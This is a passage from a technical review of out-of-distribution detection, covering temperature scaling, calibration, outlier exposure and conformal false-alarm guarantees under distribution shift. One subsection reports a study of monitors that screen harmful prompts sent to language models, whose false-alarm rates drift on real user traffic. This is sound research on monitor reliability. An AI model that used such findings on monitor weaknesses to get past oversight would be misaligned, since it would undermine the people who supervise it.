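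The paper illustrates this with a picture of a dog from CIFAR-10. The network's logits for "dog" and "cat" were close, while those for vehicles were much lower, because some classes in the training data resemble each other and others don't. An outlier from another dataset had one large logit and the rest bunched together. In the table, the logits 3, 2 and −10 resemble the dog's, and 2, 0 and 0 resemble the outlier's, so the high temperature gives the right order here.

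The benefit levels off above a temperature of about 100, as the ranking comes to depend on $U_1$ alone. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) derive the same ranking, starting from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a uniform distribution and the softmax output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $U$ is the largest logit minus the mean of all the logits, the divergence lies between $U - \ln K$ and $U$. Since $U$ is $U_1$ multiplied by $(K-1)/K$, it ranks inputs in the same order. $U$ is also not a probability, so there is no accuracy for it to match.

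At ODIN's usual temperature of 1,000, with ten classes and an average gap of 20 between logits, the top probability is about 10.2%. The paper's DenseNet classified 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so confidences like that would be about 85 percentage points too low. ODIN still improved detection. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it cut the share of missed outliers from 69.4% to 17.6% on cropped pictures of scenes.

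Temperature is only part of the reason for that figure. ODIN also slightly changes the pixels of each image in the direction that raises its top probability, which tends to rise more for ID images than for outliers. The experimenters chose both the temperature and the size of that change using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset. A developer who doesn't know what outliers to expect would not have such images.

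*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) provides a cleaner comparison, using ODIN on ImageNet with a temperature of 1,000 and without nudging the inputs. Averaged over four outlier datasets, the share of outliers missed fell from 77.0% to 73.0% with one network and from 64.5% to 53.2% with another. The AUROC rose by 3 and 5 points, respectively.

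For their own score, GradNorm, a high temperature was harmful. GradNorm measures how strongly the last layer's weights would have to respond to pull the prediction towards equal probabilities, and the response is usually larger for ID images. With the sign reversed so that higher means more OOD, the score works out as

$$s_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = -\frac{1}{KT}\Bigl(\sum_i |h_i(x)|\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{j} \bigl|1 - K p_j(x)\bigr|\Bigr),$$

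where $h_i$ are the features and $p_j$ the softmax probabilities at temperature $T$. The averages over the same four outlier datasets were:

| Temperature | Outliers missed (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| 0.5 | 67.0% | 78.3% |
| 1 | 54.7% | 86.3% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 86.1% |
| 4 | 63.1% | 81.6% |
| 1,024 | 70.9% | 76.8% |

A temperature of 1 was best on average, though 2 was better on both collections of scenes. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline at high temperatures to all the probabilities approaching $1/K$, which makes the second factor approach zero for every image. That can't be the whole explanation, because shrinking every score in the same proportion would not change the ranking. At high temperatures the factor also becomes proportional to the average distance of the logits from their mean, which apparently separates these outliers less well.

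At very low temperatures, nearly all the probability goes to one class and the second factor is almost the same for every image, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the features. Consistent with this, scoring by the features alone missed 71.0% of outliers, the same as GradNorm at a temperature of 0.0625.

On the same network, a temperature of about 1,000 improved the softmax score and removed most of GradNorm's advantage. Calibrating that network would set a single temperature, the one that best fits the labels of in-distribution images. There is no reason to expect that temperature to be the best for either score.

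### Experiments that measured both

The two properties may still go together in practice, even if neither requires the other. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, measured both before and after a change in training. Their loss function adds a penalty to the usual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[\text{KL}(\text{uniform} \,\|\, p(x))\bigr]$$

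The first term rewards correct labels on ID images. The second penalises any departure from equal probabilities on outliers, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The outliers come from a second network, trained alongside the classifier to generate images at the edge of the ID distribution. The hope is that a classifier trained to give near-equal probabilities just outside the ID data will also do so further away.

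They trained classifiers on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of scenes from LSUN, a collection of pictures of places, that a softmax detector caught while accepting 95% of ID images:

| ID data | Training | Calibration error | After temperature scaling | Scenes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ordinary | 5.30% | 2.80% | 46.3% |
| SVHN | joint | 5.13% | 1.39% | 98.9% |
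| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 18.45% | 7.07% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | joint | 14.62% | 6.19% | 39.1% |

Calibration and detection both improved, and Lee and colleagues present the lower calibration error as a further benefit of the method. For house numbers, however, the calibration error fell only from 5.30% to 5.13%, which is very unlikely to explain why the detection rate more than doubled. Temperature scaling alone gave the ordinary house-number network a lower error, 2.80%, than the jointly trained network had without scaling. The penalty on outliers is a much likelier cause of the better detection, and it barely affects the calibration error, which is measured only on ID images.

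These results cover only a few networks, and the experimenters again used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose settings such as $\beta$. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a broader test, with 16 detection methods and five datasets of medical and other tabular records, and found that calibration improved the AUROC only marginally. They say calibration may help with some kinds of network, but they know of no general proof.

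Tian and colleagues make the best case for treating detection and calibration together. They observe that researchers usually study the two separately, although both rest on the idea that confidence should fall when the data shift. They split each logit into the length of the feature vector and a part that depends on the vector's angle to that class's weights. They expect changes of style, such as noise, to affect the length, and new classes to affect the angle. Their training method makes both parts more sensitive to change, and a separate step after training adjusts a small part of the network for calibration. This is a reason to think that one method can serve both purposes, but it doesn't show that detection requires calibration. The need for a separate calibration step also suggests that calibration doesn't simply follow from detection.

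### Confidence away from the training data

Calibration is only weakly linked to out-of-distribution detection because calibration error is an average over in-distribution (ID) inputs, so changing a classifier's output on any other input doesn't affect it. For example, two food classifiers could give identical outputs for every photograph of food, but on selfies one could give a top probability of 20% and the other 100%. They would have the same accuracy, the same calibration error and, for any given threshold, the same false-alarm rate. Yet one could be an excellent detector of selfies and the other useless, and no number of labelled food photographs would show which is which.

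Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that a common kind of network, one with ReLU activations, tends to be confident about strange inputs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues build on this result. ReLU activations replace negative values with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Suppose we multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point, $\alpha x$ stays in a single region, and each logit has the form $a_k \alpha + b_k$. Unless the largest slopes tie, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit, and the top probability approaches 1. Temperature scaling only delays this. If the logits of two classes differ by $0.1\alpha$, the confidence reaches 99.995% at $\alpha = 100$, or at $\alpha = 200$ with a temperature of 2.

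A later proof by Ulmer and Cinà shows that, under certain conditions, scaling one variable is enough. Azizmalayeri and colleagues made their artificial outliers for the intensive-care data this way, multiplying one variable in each patient's record by 10, 100 or 1,000, which produced the three falling AUROCs given earlier. An AUROC of 13.2% means that an outlier usually got a higher confidence than a genuine record, and the most extreme records were the hardest to detect. On the same network, the Mahalanobis distance did better as the outliers moved further away, with AUROCs of 77.8%, 91.7% and 93.6%. The softmax score also improved with distance when the classifier was a transformer, which does not fit the assumptions of the proof.

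Their remedy adds a term to the OOD score for unusually large features:

$$s_{\text{new}}(x) = s(x) + \lambda \,\bigl\lVert \max(h(x) - c,\, 0) \bigr\rVert_2$$

The cutoff $c$ is slightly above nearly all the feature values in a set of ID records, so the extra term, weighted by $\lambda$, is close to zero for ordinary patients. On the records with one variable multiplied by 1,000, adding this term raised the softmax score's AUROC from 13.2% to 93.6%. The class probabilities, and therefore their calibration, did not change.

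Pixel values have a fixed range, so no pixel can be 1,000 times brighter than white. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a larger CIFAR-10 network on outliers from other image collections, the extra term raised the softmax score's AUROC only from 88.4% to 88.7%. Most of the remaining errors there must have a cause other than extreme inputs.

### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, locate that cause in what a classifier learns. Training on cats and dogs teaches a network to separate cats from dogs, but doesn't require it to learn what makes either different from an aeroplane. Its class probabilities express uncertainty about which known label is right, not about whether the input belongs to the ID distribution. The network can therefore be confident about an input from outside that distribution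 and uncertain about one from within it.

An ID input can have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and human annotators have recorded which photographs have more than one correct label. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet were less certain about these photographs than about other ID images. When the researchers compared only these photographs with images from classes outside ImageNet, the softmax score and similar scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

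Better calibration would not remove this error, because a calibrated classifier *should* be unsure about such photographs. Calibration could even make detection worse. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 50% confidence to the fifth of food photographs that are ambiguous, 95% to the other food photographs and 70% to selfies. The AUROC is 0.8. An overconfident classifier that gave the ambiguous photographs 90%, the others 99% and selfies 80% would have an AUROC of 1. The figures are contrived, but they show that a calibrated classifier can be worse at separating selfies from food than an overconfident one.

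An OOD input can also get a confident label. On pictures of striped textures, the scores that Li and colleagues tested did about as well as guessing. Across 14 ImageNet networks and several outlier datasets, scores that use the logits missed over 60% of outliers on average when set to accept 95% of ID images. Li and colleagues report a similar failure in language, where a model that was 96% accurate at classifying whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But accepting those examples may well be correct by the standard that most researchers in the field use, because SNLI has the same task and the same three answers.

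Using features instead of class probabilities doesn't avoid the difficulty. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The training task hadn't required any feature that distinguishes dogs from cats. The features of the two animals overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

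To find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both ID and OOD features. No real detector would have the OOD features in advance. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder outliers from ImageNet images. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features, but a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, so this error is better read as a rough estimate of how much the features contribute.

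Some of the error came from features irrelevant to the outliers being tested. When the experimenters used knowledge of the outliers to keep only the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one outlier dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer could not choose them beforehand.

Even a perfect model of the ID data may not give the best detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact ID density ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the ID mean far below zero ranks larger values as more OOD and has an AUROC of 0.92. The wrong model does better because the OOD inputs happen to lie to the right of the ID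 data, which no one could learn from the ID data alone.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this limit formally in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough labelled ID examples and no OOD ones, gets as close as desired to the lowest error that its class of models allows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of ID and OOD distributions in a permitted set. They proved that no algorithm can do so when the set includes every combination, for any class of models that contains more than one detector.

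A variant of the earlier example shows why. ID scores have mean 0, and OOD scores have mean 3 in one world and −3 in another. The training data are the same in both worlds, so the algorithm must produce the same detector. With 5% false alarms, a detector built for the first world would catch 91% of the outliers there and almost none in the second. A detector that flags both extremes would catch 85% in either world, which is less than the 91% caught by a detector built for that world.

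Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be learned in some narrower settings. One such setting requires a finite number of possible inputs, no overlap between ID and OOD inputs, and a sufficiently rich class of models. An algorithm could then, in principle, be trained on every possible ID input and flag everything else. The number of possible digital images is finite, but no training set could include every photograph of food that users might take.

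### Outliers in training, larger models and benchmark results

Outlier exposure gives the classifier some outliers during training, which supply the kind of information that ID data lack. The results depend on how well these outliers represent later ones. When Lee and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, its detection rate for LSUN scenes rose from 46% to 100%. When they instead trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers, its detection rate for house numbers rose from 14% to nearly 100%, but its rate for scenes fell from 14.0% to 10.5%.

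Giving outliers their own class was worse in the same test. The classifier caught 99.6% of house numbers and none of the three kinds of outlier missing from training. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

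Outlier exposure can also reduce a network's accuracy. Li and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one with outlier exposure. The second detected most kinds of new class better, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes was more than 10% lower. Training the network to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images seems to have made it worse at classifying images it should have handled.

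Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that outlier exposure shouldn't train a network to give every class equal probability on outliers, because a school bus, for example, looks more like a truck than a cat. Their target is the network's own prediction for each outlier, softened by a temperature that the network learns during training. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, this lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 0.6% for outliers that resemble the ID data and by 9.1% for those that don't. The reductions on CIFAR-10 and on a 200-class version of ImageNet were between 2% and 2.6%.

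Wan and colleagues use temperature to shape the training targets, not to calibrate the finished classifier. Equal probabilities are the best-calibrated output a softmax can give for an outlier, but if their argument is right, the best target for detection is different.

A second reply is that larger models with broader training learn many features that a small classifier would have no use for. Li and colleagues agree that this generally helps, but progress was slow on outliers that resemble ImageNet images. Even with the largest model they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on a huge collection of internet images, the oracle's AUROC was below 95%. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every model size. Much of that gap closed when they used knowledge of the outliers to choose the relevant features, so the larger models had often learned the necessary features, but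 the detector had no way to find them.

These detectors often work. ODIN missed fewer than 9% of the outliers in every test of its DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues themselves describe the simple softmax score as still highly competitive on benchmarks. Class probabilities therefore carry useful information about many outliers, although Li and colleagues' argument rules out a guarantee that they do so for all of them.

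The successes also come mostly on outliers that look unlike the ID data. In one of ODIN's harder tests, the classifier learned 80 of the classes in CIFAR-100, and the other 20 served as outliers. With a DenseNet, the softmax score missed 84% of these outliers and ODIN missed 81%. A developer who expects similar outliers has to test on them and can't rely on the classifier's calibration error instead.

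## Why a false-alarm guarantee needs a stable distribution

A short proof shows how to keep the false-alarm rate at or below a chosen level with any scoring function, even if the classifier's confidence is badly calibrated. But the proof requires a fixed model and a static distribution.

### The ranking argument

With 19 calibration photographs, a detector can meet a 5% false-alarm target by raising an alarm only when a new food photograph scores higher than all 19. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, each of the 20 photographs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability of a false alarm is 1/20, or 5%.

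The conformal p-value $u(x)$ extends this to any number $n$ of calibration examples. As before, it is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one, divided by $n+1$. If no two scores tie, the numerator is the new input's rank, counted from the top. The detector raises an alarm when $u(x) \le \alpha$, which means that the rank is at most $\ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, the whole-number part of $\alpha(n+1)$. If all orders of the $n+1$ inputs are equally likely, each rank has probability $1/(n+1)$, and so

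$$P(u(X) \le \alpha \mid X \text{ is ID}) = \frac{\ell}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Ties can only lower this probability, because the p-value counts a calibration score equal to the new one as if it were higher. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) derive the result as a special case of the permutation test, which compares the data in their actual order with the same data in every other order.

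The "+1" is there because the new input is ranked along with the calibration examples. A simpler rule omits it and uses the score in position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold. With 20 examples and a 5% target, that threshold is the 19th-lowest score. A new food photograph exceeds it if it ranks in the top two of 21, which happens with probability 9.5%, almost twice the target. With 1,000 examples, the probability is 5.1%. The "+1" also prevents a p-value of zero. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) points out that a finite calibration set should never produce one.

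The assumption that all orders are equally likely is called exchangeability. Formally, $Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}$ are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent.

The proof needs a stable distribution because the new input is one of the $n+1$ inputs that must be interchangeable. If users start photographing their dinners by candlelight after the developer has collected the calibration set, a new photograph is no longer interchangeable with the old ones. If candlelight also raises the scores, new photographs will take more than their share of the top ranks.

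A stable distribution is not enough by itself. Suppose the 19 calibration photographs are near-copies, taken seconds apart at the same table. Each one alone may be a typical draw from the ID distribution, but their scores are almost identical. An unrelated food photograph therefore has about an even chance of scoring higher than all of them, which makes the false-alarm rate about 50% instead of 5%.

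### A score that treats every input alike

The proof relies on ranking the scores, so the scores must be exchangeable as well as the photographs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes this condition as symmetry, meaning that the calibration scores and the new score must be produced in the same way, with none treated differently from the others.

*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to achieve this. One is to recompute every score whenever a new input arrives, using a data set that includes the new input. This treats all $n+1$ inputs the same way, but it could require retraining a neural network for every upload. The other is to split the ID data in two, build the scoring function from one part and use the rest as the calibration set. The function is then fixed before it scores the calibration examples or the new input.

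Reusing the training examples as the calibration set breaks the symmetry between calibration examples and new ones. For example, if a nearest-neighbour detector scores each photograph by its distance to the closest stored one, every training photograph scores zero because it is its own closest neighbour. A threshold set on those scores would also be zero, so the detector would flag every new photograph that isn't an exact copy of a stored one.

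The effect on the softmax score is milder but in the same direction. Large networks are especially confident about their training examples, so the OOD scores of these examples are unusually low. A threshold set from these scores is therefore too low, and new food photographs exceed it too often.

In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) set aside 5,000 calibration images from the training set of each ID dataset and used the other 45,000 to compute class means and similar statistics. But the networks were pretrained and had probably seen all 50,000 images, in which case the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the experiments. The measured false-alarm rates still stayed below the target, perhaps because the procedure is conservative in other ways.

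A developer can also break the symmetry without training on the calibration set, for instance by trying ten scoring functions on it and keeping the one that looks best. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* therefore requires calibration data that are independent of everything used to design the score. Updating the network after calibration breaks the same step of the proof, because the new input then gets its score from a different function than the calibration data did.

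### One calibration set instead of the average

The guarantee averages over calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set has its own false-alarm rate. This rate has a known distribution if the scores are continuous and the examples independent. For each calibration score, take the share of all ID inputs that would score higher. These $n$ shares behave like $n$ random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The detector flags inputs that beat the $\ell$-th highest calibration score, so its true false-alarm rate is the $\ell$-th smallest of those random numbers, which follows a Beta$(\ell,\, n+1-\ell)$ distribution. The result goes back to Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). For a 5% target:

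| Calibration examples | Distribution of the true rate | Standard deviation | Chance that it exceeds 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Beta(5, 95) | 2.2 points | 28% |
| 999 | Beta(50, 950) | 0.7 points | 8% |
| 9,999 | Beta(500, 9,500) | 0.2 points | below 0.01% |

With 99 calibration examples, nearly one developer in ten would get a false-alarm rate above 8% and would be unable to tell from the calibration data.

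Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the formula on about 530,000 pictures of house numbers. They divided the pictures into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a target false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining pictures, roughly 520,000. The 53 rates fitted a beta distribution with almost exactly the predicted parameters, which imply a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

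Lower false-alarm targets need more data for the same relative precision. According to Bates and colleagues, with $n$ calibration examples and a target of $\alpha$, the standard deviation of the actual false-alarm rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$ of the target. A 1% target therefore needs five times as many examples as a 5% target. With 1,600 examples and a 1% target, the standard deviation is still a quarter of the target, so a developer could get a rate of 1.5%.

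Combining the p-values of many inputs can also raise the false-alarm rate. Fisher's method, a standard test of whether a batch contains any outliers, adds up the logarithms of the batch's p-values and assumes that the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set, and an unlucky set can make them all too small. Bates and colleagues show that when each batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

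### Buying a stronger guarantee

The stricter rules mentioned earlier are meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* searches for the largest cut-off whose beta distribution meets this condition. For a 5% target and 90% confidence, the p-value cut-off is 2% with 99 calibration examples, 4.1% with 999 and 4.7% with 9,999. In the running example, where ID scores have mean 0 and OOD scores have mean 3, the corresponding detection rates would be roughly 83%, 90% and 91%. A small calibration set therefore lowers the detection rate even when the developer handles it correctly.

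That search covers one target chosen beforehand. Bates and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every target at once, so that a developer could look at the results before choosing a threshold. They derived a sequence of limits $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ for $n$ uniform random numbers sorted from smallest to largest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every number lies below its corresponding limit. They then replaced a p-value of $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to 3.8%, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to about 0.46%. They chose limits that stay tight for small p-values, since only those raise alarms. The same limits give an upper bound on the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

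The adjustment reduces detection much more on some datasets than on others. In tests that aimed to keep false alarms to 20% of all alarms, it barely changed the detection rate on a dataset called Shuttle, from 98.1% to 98.0%, but cut it from 41.7% to 9.6% on a dataset of digits. It did bring false alarms on the digits under the target for more of the simulated users. Without it, at least 26.6% of alarms were false for the unluckiest tenth of users, and with it that figure fell to 17.3%.

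Magesh and colleagues address a detector that combines $K$ different scores, on the grounds that no single score catches every kind of outlier. Each score gets its own p-value. The detector sorts them and raises an alarm if, for some $i$, the $i$-th smallest is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\, i}{K(1+\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K} 1/j}.$$

The sum allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor $1+\epsilon$ leaves a margin for an unlucky calibration set. The theorem guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the calibration set is large enough. With five scores, a 5% target and $\epsilon = 1$, a single score can raise the alarm on its own only if its p-value is below about 0.22%, which requires at least 456 calibration examples. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the detector more sensitive, but the guarantee then requires more calibration examples.

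Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but Bates and colleagues' stronger bounds also require the examples to be independent. Otherwise the calibration examples could all share some peculiarity, as photographs from one table might, and a larger set of them would not protect against this.

Novello and colleagues applied the adjustment to OpenOOD, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues extended. To be 99% sure of not understating the false-alarm rates behind an AUROC, they had to lower the AUROC by roughly one or two points. For example, the AUROC for nearest-neighbour distance fell from 90.7% to 89.7% on outliers that resemble CIFAR-10. They point out that the best methods often lead by only a fraction of a point. However, the adjustment lowers most methods' scores by similar amounts, so it is more useful for judging how far to trust each score than for deciding which method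 is better.

### When the distribution moves

Every version of the guarantee so far assumes that new ID inputs are like the calibration examples. How much is lost when they are not depends on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(t) - q(t)|\, dt.$$

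Here $p$ and $q$ are the densities. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. "The score exceeds $\tau$" is one such event, so if $P$ is the old distribution of ID scores and $Q$ the new one, then

$$Q(S > \tau) \le P(S > \tau) + d_{\text{TV}}(P, Q).$$

*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves a similar bound by pairing draws from the two distributions. One can always pair them so that the two draws differ with probability only $d_{\text{TV}}$. The same argument applies to a detector. It raises an alarm on both draws in an identical pair or on neither, so only pairs that differ can add false alarms.

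Suppose ID scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and their mean rises from 0 to 0.5. The two densities cross at 0.25, so the event whose probability changes most is a score above 0.25. Its probability rises from 40.1% to 59.9%, which makes the total variation distance 0.20. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate could therefore reach a rate of up to 25% after the shift. If the detector flags scores above 1.645, its rate actually rises to 12.6%.

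The bound is loose here because the distribution changes mostly around its middle, far below the threshold. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) criticises total variation for ignoring where two distributions differ. The actual loss is the gap between the old and new distribution functions at the threshold, and *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines it the same way. A shift can even reduce false alarms. If the mean had fallen to −0.5, the rate would have dropped to 1.6%.

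Near-worst cases are plausible, though. If a fifth of the food photographs come to show a regional dish missing from the calibration set, and all of those photographs score above the threshold, the false-alarm rate becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%.

The guarantee therefore requires only that the share of ID inputs scoring above the threshold remain stable, which is a weaker condition than a static data distribution. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) observes that any shift affects a conformal guarantee only through the distribution of scores. If every phone began to stamp the date in the corner of its photographs, new images would be easy to tell from old ones, and the total variation distance between them could be close to 1. But if the score ignored the stamp, the false-alarm rate would stay the same.

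The calibration set contains no information about next month's photographs, so a developer can compute the bound only by assuming a size for the shift or by collecting new ID examples.

Barber and colleagues' *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a more general bound for data that drift gradually, so that the calibration examples may not even resemble one another. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates it, the result concerns prediction sets, but the same argument applies to alarms. Let $Z$ be the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new input, and $Z^i$ the same sequence with the $i$-th example and the new input swapped. The false-alarm probability is then at most

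$$\alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i).$$

Each term measures how noticeable a swap would be. Under exchangeability, swaps make no difference, so all the terms are zero and the original guarantee holds. Methods that relax exchangeability give less weight to examples unlike the new input, which is meant to shrink the sum.

### What the guarantee never covered

Even when the data are stable, the proof covers only ID inputs. An OOD input isn't exchangeable with the calibration examples, so it could have any rank among them. Magesh and colleagues note that no theory can guarantee a detection rate without some prior knowledge of the possible outliers.

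*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* shows that detectors with the same false-alarm rate can catch very different shares of OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and false alarms held at 5%, the Mahalanobis score caught 4.3% of images from ImageNet, slightly fewer than a detector that flags 5% of images at random. The paper's best method, which combines 24 scores, caught 95.7% of the same images and 99.3% of images of house numbers.

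Developers of fire alarms have the advantage of knowing what they want to detect. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the rate at which a camera-based detector misses fires. The ranking argument also works on a calibration set of fires, where it limits misses instead of false alarms. It then assumes that future fires will resemble those in the calibration set, just as a false-alarm guarantee assumes that future ordinary scenes will resemble the ones used for calibration.

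The guarantee also doesn't necessarily hold within each subgroup of ID inputs, as the earlier example of pizzas and curries showed. Giving each subgroup its own threshold, which statisticians call Mondrian calibration, fixes this because the ranking argument then applies within each subgroup. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' claims about an electricity grid, calibrates six types of claim separately because their scores have different distributions. It computes a claim's p-value by comparing its score only with those of correct claims of the same type.

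Separate calibration also keeps the false-alarm rate stable when the mix of groups changes. If a detector flags 5% of pizzas and 5% of curries, the overall rate is 5% whatever the mix. Exchangeability then has to hold only among the pizzas and among the curries. A change in how curries look would still break it, and so would a legitimate dish that belongs to neither group.

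## What happens when the inputs change

When the inputs shift, some of the metrics a developer watches can double while others stay the same. In the running example, ID scores have a mean of 0, OOD scores have a mean of 3, and the threshold is 1.645. Suppose dim winter light raises the score of every upload, including selfies, by 0.5, and the threshold stays the same. The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%, and the detection rate from 91% to 97%. The AUROC doesn't change, because the scores keep their order.

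The table adds three other shifts. The last two columns assume 10,000 uploads, of which 100 are OOD.

| Change in scores | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 91% | 0.98 | 586 | 16% |
| All rise by 0.5 | 12.6% | 97% | 0.98 | 1,345 | 7% |
| All fall by 0.5 | 1.6% | 80% | 0.98 | 239 | 34% |
| Only ID scores rise by 0.5 | 12.6% | 91% | 0.96 | 1,340 | 7% |
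| Only OOD scores fall by 1 | 5.0% | 64% | 0.92 | 559 | 11% |

A rise in all the scores is easy to notice because the reviewers' workload more than doubles. A fall is harder to notice. The detector misses 20 selfies instead of 9, but nobody looks at the uploads it accepts. The reviewers see only that they get fewer than half as many alarms and that a third of them are real instead of a sixth. The change in the last row is nearly as hard to notice, because the number of alarms barely changes and the false-alarm rate on a fresh set of food photographs would still be 5%.

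The mix of ordinary uploads can also change without any photograph looking new. With a fixed threshold, the overall false-alarm rate is the average of the class rates $\alpha_c$, weighted by each class's share $\pi_c$ of the food photographs:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \sum_c \pi_c\, \alpha_c.$$

In the earlier example of pizzas and curries, a larger share of curry raised the overall rate from 5% to 7.4%. If scores within each dish are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same change lowers the AUROC only from 98.4% to 97.6%. The overall rate is always between the lowest and highest class rates. For the ImageNet detector that Guarrera and colleagues tested, the class rates ranged from 0% to 27%, so a change of mix could raise the overall rate a lot.

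### Harmless prompts from real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how far false-alarm rates can drift in monitors that screen prompts sent to language models. Most of these monitors compute a score from the model's internal activity as it processes the prompt. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 examples from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots.

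One monitor, tested with four language models, flagged close to 5% of Dolly prompts that were not used to set its threshold. In the first collection of real traffic, it flagged 11.6%, 23.6%, 25.2% and 27.2% of prompts, depending on the language model. In a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of monitor and language model exceeded the target rate. The other combination flagged only 1.6%, so the rate can also fall below the target.

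A threshold based on 200 examples is imprecise even without a shift. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance alone could plausibly raise the measured rate to about 9%, but most of the combinations exceeded that. Two of the monitors had also used other Dolly prompts as reference examples of harmless text, which may have made Dolly prompts score unusually low. This is the broken symmetry described in the previous section. But a much simpler score, based on how predictable the text is, uses no reference examples and still flagged between 12% and 17% of the first collection. The difference between curated and real prompts therefore seems to matter independently of the reference examples.

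### What should count as out-of-distribution

Everyone agrees that a detector should let harmless prompts through. It is less obvious whether it should flag a pizza photographed by candlelight when all the training photographs were taken in daylight.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say the detector should accept images of familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. They argue that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data, so rejecting these images works against the classifier. In full-spectrum detection, the ID test set includes such images, and only new classes count as OOD.

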